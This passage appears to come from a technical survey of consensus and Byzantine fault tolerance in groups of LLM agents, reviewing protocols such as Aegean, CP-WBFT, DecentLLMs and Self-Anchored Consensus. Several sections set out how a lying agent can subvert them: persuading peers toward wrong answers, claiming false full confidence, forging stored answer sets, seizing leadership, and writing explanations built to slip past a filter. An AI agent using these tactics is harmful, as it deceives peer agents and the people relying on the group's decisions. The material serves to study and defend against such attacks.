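To rule this out, whichever f or fewer agents are treated as possibly Byzantine, and whichever two separate camps are picked from the rest, at least one camp must have a member that hears from f + 1 or more of the remaining agents outside its camp. That member can't discard all of their numbers as too high or too low, so at least one of them influences it. Anand and Pappas checked every possible division of one network and found that it met this condition with up to four Byzantine agents but not with five.

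The filter made little difference on this network, because the agents usually agreed without it when there were four Byzantine agents or fewer. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many links. That can't be the full explanation, since unfiltered agents did badly in the main experiment, where every agent was linked to every other. Having fewer numbers to read may have made the task easier for such a small model, but the experiment doesn't test this.

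### Stronger models and easier games

No one seems to have published a rerun of either number game with a leading model. The agent framework Swarms offers code for the first game, with GPT-5.4 as the default model, but gives no results. Its version is easier because agents act one after another and see the changes earlier agents have just made.

Taking turns probably helps a lot, because two agents can't accidentally swap numbers if the second knows what the first has done. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) spoke in turn for up to ten rounds. They discussed how many discs were in a jar, how good a scientific paper was, how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour looked and who would win World Cup matches, and reached consensus in 1,241 of 1,244 discussions.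 Three agents with evidence to discuss have an easier task than 16 agents with random numbers, so the better models don't fully explain the result.

Having only two options also helps. The best models of 2025 almost always passed AgentsNet's consensus task, a choice between 0 and 1. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied larger groups choosing between two equally good opinions. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone's current opinion and chooses its own. If m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, most models choose that opinion with a probability close to

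P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion and 20 hold the second, so m = 0.2. A model with β = 1 chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, and one with β = 4 chooses it 83% of the time. For the group to become unanimous in a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

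In most models, β falls as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The University of Konstanz's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these figures with the 150 to 200 people a person can keep up social ties with. The comparison is loose, because people can vote on a question without knowing each other.

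The newest models may not have such a limit. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimated β from single agents' answers to long lists of opinions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even narrow majorities however long the list was, while GPT-4o became less reliable as the list grew. GPT-4o no longer showed this decline when the prompt also gave the number of agents on each side.

GPT-4o could also tell which opinion was more common in a long list when Itkin asked only that. It seems to have trouble counting opinions and choosing one at the same time. A line of code that counts the votes gives this older model an ability that otherwise only newer models have.

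### When agents prefer different outcomes

Agents in real teams may care which option wins. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, put 36 agents in a network and had them choose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same colour, those who preferred it earned £0.20 and the others £0.15. Otherwise nobody earned anything.

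OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Under the same conditions, six older open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families did so in 2 of 1,080. Some of them did better when each message went to the whole group. Mistral Large then succeeded in 28 of 30 games on one type of network. When its agents could also write privately to individual neighbours, the number of successes fell to 13.

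GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose a different colour from most of their neighbours much less often than the older models did. They also sent more useful messages, reporting which colours their neighbours had chosen and what lay beyond those neighbours, whereas many of the older models' messages were general appeals to cooperate.

The type of network still made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's successes, out of 30 games in each setting, were:

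| Network | Agents can message neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many links | 30 | 28 |
| Local links plus random long-distance ones | 30 | 23 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 18 | 0 |

In the last network, nearly all of an agent's neighbours belong to its own group. Once all four members choose red, each sees a red majority, even if the next group is entirely blue. If agents follow the majority, the groups then stay on different colours. Messages help because agents can use them to learn what is happening further away, but 12 of the 30 games with messages still failed.

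### Agreeing on a plan

Most team decisions are much more complex than choosing a number or a colour. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) asked groups of four agents how many workers a business would need in each of three roles, but never asked them to agree. Each agent had one private fact about the following week. The models were three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. Gao counted a group as agreeing if, after ten rounds, the agents' estimates for every role were within one worker of each other.

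They did so in 92.9% of runs when they could explain their estimates, but in only 8.8% when they could share only the numbers. Adding a meaningless sentence to the numbers didn't help. Explanations worked mainly because they spread the facts. When agents who could explain their estimates changed them, 51.5% of the changes brought them closer to the answer that the disclosed facts implied but not to the other agents' estimates, 3.8% did the opposite, and most of the rest brought them closer to both.

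This suggests why the number game is a poor guide to some real tasks. Its agents have no facts to share, so discussion can't give them a reason to prefer one number to another.

Discussion works less well when the facts are hard to combine. In Gao's second task, six agents held facts that included two descriptions of the same contract in different units, and a new contract along with its cancellation. Even with explanations, only 41.7% of runs ended in agreement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups agreed on an accurate answer in all 40 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 groups in 38, but GPT-5.6 Sol groups did so in only five. Gao ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher effort.

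Larger groups can exchange many messages and still disagree widely. In one *Silo-Bench* task, 100 agents had to calculate a single checksum from data spread among them, and they submitted 12 different answers. In another task, ten agents avoided such disagreement by each checking its understanding with two neighbours before submitting an answer.

Gao's groups could reach a decision without agreeing, because the task defined the decision as the median of their final estimates. In 30% of runs of the harder task with explanations, the median was accurate even though the agents still disagreed.

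## When a changing majority counts as a decision

Many systems end a discussion once most of the agents give the same answer, but that majority may not last. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, three agents answer a question about a sequence of prime numbers with 17, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, agent 1 finds a mistake in its own, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13.

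Agents 1 and 2 formed the majority for 17, and agents 1 and 3 now form the majority for 13, though no agent has crashed or lied. Quorum overlap normally prevents such conflicting majorities, but here the software prompts every agent to reconsider its answer in each round, so agent 1 can support 17 in one round and 13 in a later one.

A classical protocol could make 17 final after the first round, which would be a valid consensus on a wrong answer. Waiting isn't always better, because agents also change their answers when they merely reconsider. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o agents that had disagreed on exam questions changed their answers this way 37% of the time.

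### How Aegean works

Aegean, the protocol in *Reaching Agreement*, treats an answer as settled when enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row. The user sets two numbers: α is how many agents must agree, and β is how many consecutive rounds the agreement must last. With three agents, both are normally two. The protocol has five steps:

1. The agents elect a leader for a numbered term, much as in Raft, except that even an agent that missed earlier rounds may lead.
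2. The leader sends out the task. Each agent works alone and returns an answer with its reasoning. The leader waits until it has answers from a majority of the group, including its own.
3. The leader sends this set of answers to everyone. Each agent stores the set, reads it and writes a refined answer.
4. The refined answers from a majority become the next set, and the leader repeats step 3.
5. Once the same answer has had α supporters for β rounds in a row, the leader outputs it and cancels any agents still working.

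Suppose agent 1 leads and the first answers are 17, 17 and 13. The answer 17 has two supporters, so its count is one. The next answers are 13, 17 and 13. Now 13 has two supporters, and the count starts again at one. In the third round, agents 1 and 3 answer 13 again while agent 2 is still working. The count for 13 reaches two, so agent 1 outputs 13 and cancels agent 2. If those two answers had differed, agent 1 would have had to wait for agent 2, because each answer would have had only one supporter.

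Suppose instead that agent 1 crashes while sending out the second set (13, 17, 13), which reaches only agent 3. Agent 2 becomes leader of term 2 and asks for everyone's stored sets. Its own is from the first round and agent 3's is from the second, so it sends out agent 3's and the discussion continues from there. If the second set had reached nobody, the group would have gone back to the first. This wouldn't undo any answer already output, because a leader may output an answer from a set only after a majority have replied to that set. Agents store a set before replying to it, so any later majority includes an agent with a copy.

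Aegean therefore needs a majority of its agents to be working. The paper's formula for the number of crashes Aegean can survive, (N − 1)/2 rounded up, would allow two crashes among four agents. This is probably a mistake, since two crashes would leave only two working agents, and a majority of four is three.

### What Aegean guarantees

The researchers define their guarantees with a function that scores the quality of any solution. No agent can compute this function. It only gives "better" a meaning in the proofs. The guarantees are:

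- refinement termination: some working agent eventually outputs a solution;
- refinement validity: every output is at least as good as the best answer that some majority of the agents would have produced alone;
- refinement monotonicity: no output is worse than an earlier one.

Suppose five agents working alone would produce answers that score 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. The weakest majority is the first three agents, and their best answer scores 5. Refinement validity therefore requires an answer at least as good as the median agent's, whereas classical validity would allow the answer that scores 3. This requirement is still modest, because a group whose first answers are 17, 17 and 13 can satisfy it by outputting 17, even when 17 is wrong.

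Aegean replaces the classical agreement property with monotonicity, so it may output 17 and later change its answer to 13. This is fine for a mathematics question, but only the first output matters for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a backup, because a better answer would come too late.

The termination proof shows that the leader can output something after two rounds of refinement, but it leaves out α and β. Three agents that keep giving three different answers will never satisfy α = 2. The researchers' software also has a limit of five rounds.

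### How much time it saves

Aegean saves time by not waiting for slow agents and by stopping once agreement has lasted. The researchers timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on three tests:

| Test | Rounds to converge | Fastest model | Median model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.0 | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.3 | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
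| AIME (competition mathematics) | 4.1 | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

On AIME, the slowest model took 64 times as long as the fastest. A group that needs only two of the three answers would wait about 29 seconds per round instead of 371. The slowest model varies from round to round, so removing one in advance wouldn't solve the problem. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

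The researchers compared Aegean with a system that waits for every agent in each round and takes a majority vote at the end, with a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster. The 20-fold gain comes from AIME under the heaviest load, where Aegean took 325 seconds and the other system, with a six-round limit, took 6,571. With a four-round limit, the gain was 2.9-fold. Much of the largest gap probably came from new requests queueing behind unfinished ones. With commercial models, where load mattered less, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times faster.

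This reduced accuracy only slightly. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aegean scored 47% and the slower system 49.5%, while the best single model scored 18%. On AIME, both systems scored 60%. The paper's accuracy figures aren't comparable across experiments. In another experiment, five copies of the small model Qwen3-8B scored 95.8% on AIME.

Requiring more agents to agree, or requiring agreement to last longer, improves accuracy up to a point. With five agents on olympiad problems, accepting the first answer took 17 seconds, and that answer was almost always wrong. Requiring three agents to agree raised accuracy to about 43%, and requiring four or five took longer without improving it. On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% when agreement had to last one round and about 98% when it had to last two, three or four.

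### What lasting agreement is worth

Lasting agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that keep reading each other's responses stop being independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), groups of three small models debated for up to twelve rounds. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the final answers of three debating agents were equivalent to about one independent vote, compared with about two for agents that reconsidered alone. Most groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the initial majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

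In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate professional exam questions for four rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous wrong answers. Aegean would accept any such answer that lasted two rounds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes another stopping rule, based on a statistical test used to monitor clinical trials, but this rule also relies on a measure of agreement.

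### Whether agents adopt better reasoning

The proofs of validity and monotonicity assume that an agent always produces a solution at least as good as the best one it reads. The prime-number example violates this assumption, because agent 2 reads the correct reasoning and still answers 17. If the assumption always held, every agent would match the best answer after reading it once, and there would be little reason to wait to see whether agreement lasts.

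To test the assumption, the researchers had a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, exchange answers and reasoning:

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Llama's changes | DeepSeek-R1 before | DeepSeek-R1 after | DeepSeek-R1's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 | 98% | 98% | 1 of 100 |
| MMLU | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
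| AIME | 3% | 54.4% | 70 of 90 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

The researchers conclude that weak models learn from better reasoning and strong ones ignore worse reasoning. Llama's improvement on the 90 AIME problems, from 3% to 54.4% (49 problems), is impressive, but it did not always learn from better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 of the problems, so Llama saw a correct solution to at least 14 problems that it still got wrong.

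Blind copying would also produce a score of about 54.4%. If Llama had copied DeepSeek-R1's answer on 70 problems chosen at random, about 70% of those answers, or 49, would have been right, which is 54.4% of the 90 problems. The AIME result therefore doesn't show whether Llama copied the answers or understood them.

The MMLU result is better evidence of judgement, since Llama ended up well ahead of the model whose answers it had read. But if Llama did this by picking the better of two answers, DeepSeek-R1 had the same choice and chose wrongly on at least 16 questions. DeepSeek-R1's steadiness may mean only that it rarely changes its answers, even when it should.

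Other experiments suggest that the number of peers behind an answer matters a great deal. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers. The agents were right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. Under Aegean's assumption, one correct peer should have been enough, although the assumption concerns answers that come with reasoning.

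Reasoning can mislead agents too. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, on questions that came with evidence and a message from another agent. The models could answer 2,667 of the questions from the evidence alone, but got 11% of these wrong after reading the message. One model got 32% wrong on one test. In 77 of the 82 errors that the researchers checked, the model had adopted the wrong answer given in the message. Correct messages helped the models with questions they would otherwise have missed, so an agent that ignored its peers would lose those gains.

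Discussion may therefore improve a group's answers or make them worse. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as a process in which an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, and finds that average accuracy was nearly flat. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports changes in both directions. In one mixed group of small, older models, accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 28% after two rounds of debate, although none of the models was deceptive.

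### One persuasive liar

Aegean's guarantees cover agents that stop responding but not agents that lie. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are honest and both start with the correct answer, 13, while agent 3 lies and argues well for 17. Any majority includes an honest agent, so refinement validity requires an answer at least as good as 13. But if agent 3 persuades agent 2 in the first exchange and agent 2 doesn't change back, 17 has two supporters for two rounds and the leader outputs it, even if agent 1 still supports 13.

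A higher β can make this attack easier. If the group accepted an answer after one round, it would output 13 before agent 3 could argue. Each extra round protects the group from accidental agreement but gives the liar another attempt.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured the damage from one liar in groups of three. Two honest Llama-3.1-70B agents debated hard mathematics problems with a third agent for five rounds. The honest agents' final accuracy was 42% when the third agent was another honest Llama, 71% when it was an honest gpt-oss-120b, and 22% when it was a gpt-oss-120b told to argue for a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4.1 agents were much harder to mislead. When they changed their answers, the new answer was wrong 76% of the time with the liar and 74% of the time in a group of three honest copies.

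Larger groups give some protection against liars. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an agent consult five peers before answering. Most models coped with one or two liars, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five peers lied.

Monotonicity fails if the group outputs 13, keeps discussing and is then persuaded to change its answer to 17. Agent 3 can also break monotonicity without persuading anyone. When a new leader asks for stored sets, agent 3 can invent one that contains only bad answers and give it the highest round number. Under the protocol, the leader accepts that number without checking it, so it discards the good answers and restarts from the invented set.

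Persuading the group to believe 17 doesn't stop it from finishing on time. But if agents 1 and 2 keep disagreeing, agent 3 can side with each of them in turn, so that the majority changes every round and the count of consecutive rounds with the same majority never reaches two. Agent 3 can also become leader by announcing a higher term number, because the others then move to that term and vote for agent 3. As leader, it can withhold an answer indefinitely or output 17 regardless of what the others wrote.

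Adding a different model to the group can make the honest agents harder to mislead. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly. With two honest Llama agents and a lying one, at least one honest agent ended up with a wrong answer on 31% of these problems. Replacing one of the honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%. Adding a fourth agent, signed messages and PBFT's larger quorums could stop agent 3 from inventing sets or outputting an answer by itself, but agent 2 could still believe a bad argument. Methods that weigh answers by confidence or judged quality try to reduce that danger.

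## Weighing answers by confidence or by judged quality

A plain vote gives a careless answer the same weight as a careful one. Three recent methods rate the answers instead. In CP-WBFT, each agent rates its own answer, in DecentLLMs a separate panel rates the answers, and in Self-Anchored Consensus each agent rates the answers it reads. One agent that lies about its confidence can ruin the simpler version of CP-WBFT. The other two methods resist that lie, but they depend on judges that can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

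### CP-WBFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed CP-WBFT, short for "confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance". Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the method can obtain in two ways:

- stated confidence: the prompt asks the agent to write a number after its answer;
- probed confidence: a small classifier reads the model's internal activations as it answers and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers train the classifier beforehand on questions with known answers.

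Each agent then adopts the answer of a neighbour with higher confidence than its own. Finally, the group outputs the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. If A is the set of agents that support an answer and Cᵢ is the confidence of agent i, the answer's score is

(1/|A|) Σ Cᵢ,

where the sum runs over the agents in A. The number of supporters matters only if two answers tie.

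Suppose six agents want to delete a backup, each with confidence 0.8, and agent 7 wants to keep it with confidence 0.95. The six adopt agent 7's answer and keep the backup, whereas under a majority vote they would have deleted it.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven in which six agents were "Byzantine". When every agent could hear every other, the results were:

| Test | Confidence | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group's answer right |
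|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Stated | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Probed | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | Stated | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Probed | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest (safety) | Stated | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| XSTest | Probed | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The probed version also scored 100% on GSM8K and XSTest with 14 faulty agents out of 15. Stated confidence did badly on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. This may be partly because the prompt asked agents how sure they were that they should answer, not how sure they were that their answer was right.

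When the seven agents were connected in a chain and received messages only from their neighbours, just three ended up with the right answer under the probed version. The group's answer was still always right, because the last step uses only average confidence. Whatever carries out that step has to see every agent's answer and score, and the group has to trust it.

### Why these results don't break the 3f + 1 bound

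Zheng and colleagues describe their results as exceeding the classical limit of fewer than a third Byzantine members, but that limit concerns a different adversary and a different goal.

The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the procedure and had no instructions to lie about their answers or their confidence. In the stated version, they ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest agent on GPT-4o-mini. In the probed version, they ran on Llama 3 8B and the honest agent on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first row of the table, they were right most of the time. Seven agents answered ten questions each, and 49 of the 70 answers were right. At most ten of those right answers came from the honest agent, so the six "Byzantine" agents got at least 39 of their 60 answers right.

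The choice of questions also favoured the method. The researchers used only ten for each task and picked ones that separated the stronger model from the weaker one. The 14% in the probed rows is one agent in seven, so the classifier always had a right answer to find. The six weak agents were copies of one model running with the same random seed, so they probably gave much the same wrong answers with much the same confidence. Extra copies don't change an average, which would explain why 14 weak agents did no more harm than six.

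CP-WBFT also has a different goal, which is to find a right answer. The 3f + 1 bound is about whether all honest members can be sure to reach the same decision, whatever the others do. If only one member is honest, it has no other honest member to disagree with. No theorem prevents a group from finding a right answer when its faulty members report their doubts honestly.

A real liar would claim full confidence. The probed version is harder to fool because it doesn't rely on what an agent writes. But as Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persuasion from Within*, it needs access to the internal activations of every agent, including the liar. A company that runs all seven agents on its own machines has that access, but a group of agents from different companies usually doesn't.

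### DecentLLMs

DecentLLMs, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, takes the rating away from the agent that wrote the answer. It also has no leader, so a poor answer can't win just because its author happens to be in charge. It works in four steps:

1. A user sends a question to all the workers, which answer in parallel without seeing each other's work.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five marks from 0 to 20. The marks cover contradicting known facts, inventing facts, ignoring the instructions, straying from the context and reasoning badly. Higher marks are better.
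3. The evaluators exchange their marks, and each combines them using a geometric median.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The agents send answers and marks by reliable broadcast, which gives all honest receivers the same message even if the sender tries to send them different ones. The honest evaluators therefore do the same calculation on the same marks and choose the same answer. The method requires a known limit on message delays and assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

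The geometric median of several points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For points a₁ to aₙ, it is the z that minimises

‖z − a₁‖ + ‖z − a₂‖ + … + ‖z − aₙ‖.

On a single scale, this is the ordinary median. Suppose there are only two marks, for facts and for logic, and three honest evaluators give an answer (18, 16), (16, 18) and (18, 18). A fourth evaluator lies and gives it (0, 0). The results with and without the liar are:

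| Method | Without the liar | With the liar |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (17.3, 17.3) | (13, 13) |
| Geometric median | (17.6, 17.6) | (17, 17) |

The liar lowers each mark by 4.3 points under averaging but by only 0.6 under the geometric median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe the median as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls with the same force, regardless of distance. At (17, 17), the liar's pull cancels the pull towards (18, 18), and the other two evaluators' pulls cancel each other. If the liar had given (10, 10), it would have pulled in the same direction, so the result would still be (17, 17).

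No minority of voters can move the geometric median wherever it likes. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes move the result closer to its preferred one by misreporting, and that there is no general limit on this gain. An evaluator with a preferred score may therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

### How DecentLLMs compares with leader-based voting

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. In the same paper, a leader-based vote that needed two-thirds support did so 64 times, and one that needed a majority did so 50 times.

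The researchers didn't run the leader-based systems, though. They assumed that an agent supports the leader's answer if it is better than its own. With nine workers, the fourth-best answer would get six votes and the fifth-best five. These are the worst answers that could pass under each rule, and the comparison assumes that the leader proposes them every time. Real leaders would sometimes propose the best answer, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

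The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were also much stronger than the workers, which were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Having the evaluators answer the questions themselves might have worked better than having them mark the workers' answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

In a simulation, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, however many agents were Byzantine. The time for leader-based systems grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents, because each bad leader wastes at least one round and the simulation had all of them serve before any honest one. Random rotation makes such a run of bad leaders unlikely, so DecentLLMs would usually save much less time. The comparison included the design from *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), which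 gives members' votes different weights but keeps the 3f + 1 requirement.

### How reliable the evaluators are

The paper publishes the evaluators' scores for one question. There were eight honest evaluators and one liar, which gave 100 to a Byzantine worker and 0 to everyone else. The scores for six of the ten answers were:

| Worker | Answer right? | Lowest honest score | Highest honest score | Combined score |
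|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 66 | 100 | 88.2 |
| 8 | No | 49 | 100 | 83.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 60 | 100 | 80.4 |
| 3 | Yes | 19 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 5 | No | 17 | 94 | 42.0 |
| 9 (Byzantine) | No | 0 | 39 | 28.5 |

A right answer won, but worker 8's wrong answer scored almost as high and beat two right ones. The honest evaluators often disagreed widely. GPT-4o gave worker 5's wrong answer 94 points, while the larger Qwen3 model gave it 17. The Byzantine worker was easy to spot because it put advertisements in its answers and changed numbers at random.

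The researchers then added more lying evaluators. A right answer kept winning until seven of the 15 evaluators were liars. The Byzantine worker then won, even though the eight honest evaluators were still a majority. The geometric median prevents a minority from moving the result arbitrarily far, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the liars can change the winner without moving the result very far.

A simpler rule, the ordinary median of the 15 total scores, might have worked. If the honest evaluators gave the scores in the table, that median would have been 66 for worker 7 and 39 for the Byzantine worker. On a single scale, honest evaluators on the same side of a result all pull it in exactly the same direction, so eight of them outweigh seven dishonest ones. With five separate marks, they pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel each other out, which is probably why the geometric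 median failed.

Wide disagreement among honest agents also weakens methods that filter out unusual answers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tested a filter that turns each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers and measures its angle from the centre of the group. The filter accepted anything within 0.65 radians (37°). One in ten honest explanations was more than 0.99 radians (57°) away, while 90% of the false explanations written to evade the filter fell inside the limit. Making agents write in a stricter format reduced the spread of honest explanations about twentyfold, which made the false ones stand out. Stricter marking instructions might help DecentLLMs in a similar way.

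A lone dissenter may also be right. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that an honest specialist can look like an outlier because it saw information that the others didn't. Suppose one evaluator has tried to restore the company's other backup and found it corrupt. The evaluator gives "delete" a very low score, but the geometric median limits its influence just as it would limit a liar's.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

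Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let every agent judge the answers it receives. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, has no leader, panel or central count. The designer chooses F, the largest number of unreliable neighbours an agent may have, and T, the number of rounds. Each agent first answers alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. In each round, it then:

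1. sends its answer to its neighbours;
2. scores the answers it receives;
3. discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest;
4. reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps its old one.

Suppose F is 3, and agent 1 scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Four of the neighbours' scores are below 0.8, so agent 1 discards the lowest three answers and keeps those scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have discarded only the answer scored 0.1. This rule resembles the filter Anand and Pappas used in the number game, but it sorts answers by judged quality and never discards those at the top.

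With n agents and T rounds, the method needs n(1 + 2T) model calls, because each agent makes one call to answer and two more per round, for scoring and rewriting. Seven agents make 49 calls over three rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote. An agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one call, so extra neighbours make the prompts longer but don't add calls.

As in the number game, discarding messages can split a group in two if agents have few neighbours, so Lee and colleagues require a network with enough graph robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. For example, a network isn't 2-robust if its agents form two groups and no agent has more than one neighbour in the other group.

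Self-Anchored Consensus needs an (F + 1)-robust network. Every agent then has at least one answer left after discarding F of them, and information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. When seven agents all communicate directly with each other, their network is 4-robust, so F can be at most 3.

The paper also claims that an agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every answer from a reliable agent. This is true if the agent's own answer is reliable, but it can fail for a weak agent. For example, if a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, a liar's 0.2 and every reliable agent's 0.9, it keeps the liar's answer because it discards only answers that score below its own. It does see the liar's low score when it writes its new answer. Even when the claim holds, a convincing wrong answer can get a high score.

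The method doesn't guarantee agreement either, because each agent ends with its own answer and these may differ. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement* therefore doesn't count Self-Anchored Consensus as a consensus protocol in the fault-tolerance sense.

### An agent that falsely claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared their method with the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT. The liar always reported a confidence of 1.0. In the main test, four GPT-5 agents, two weaker GPT-4o agents and one liar answered 30 commonsense questions over six rounds. F was 3, to cover the liar and the two weak agents. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, including liars, when everyone could hear everyone else:

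| Questions | Strong agents | Liars | CP-WBFT, before and after | Self-Anchored Consensus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (30) | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH (100) | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

CP-WBFT collapsed on the commonsense questions because the lying agent claimed a confidence of 1.0, which no honest agent could exceed, and agents that claimed less copied its answer. The majority answer was right on only five of the 30 questions, compared with 25 under Self-Anchored Consensus. The two weak agents can't be the main cause, because the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents also fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT on the HMMT-25 competition mathematics test, which included no weak agents.

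Thirty questions are enough to show a collapse this large, but too few to show that the new method leaves accuracy unchanged. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from about 83% at the start to 67% after one round, then was 70% after five rounds and 83% after six. If the experiment had ended after five rounds, the method would have looked clearly harmful to the strong agents.

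A simple majority vote would have beaten both methods on HMMT-25. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, a majority of the seven, answered every question correctly before any discussion. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, which took many more model calls, the majority was right 93% of the time. The method did more for weaker models. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B agents from 68% to 72% and of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B agents from 42% to 55%, despite one lying agent.

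The designer also has to choose F, which here covers both liars and honest agents that are likely to be wrong. Few designers know that number in advance. Setting F too low leaves some bad answers in, while setting it too high means that agents may discard useful answers and the network needs more links.

The liar in these tests replayed a weak model's responses to unrelated questions, so any agent that read them carefully could see that something was wrong. Ju and colleagues tested adapted versions of both methods against one persuasive liar. The honest agents' accuracy was 32% with CP-WBFT and 37% with Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with 25% with no defence and 69% with no liar.

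Self-Anchored Consensus can also fail when every agent is honest. Lee and colleagues warn that an agent may be so sure of its own wrong answer that it gives its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discards them and never corrects its mistake.

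## Shared mistakes and overconfident members

Voting corrects honest mistakes only if the agents make different ones. If seven agents misread a log entry in the same way, they all vote for the same wrong answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, name two ways this can happen. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. A single overconfident agent can also mislead the group if votes are weighted by confidence.

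### What independent votes gain

Suppose each of seven agents has a 70% chance of being right about whether a backup is safe to delete, and their errors are independent, so that one agent's error says nothing about the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

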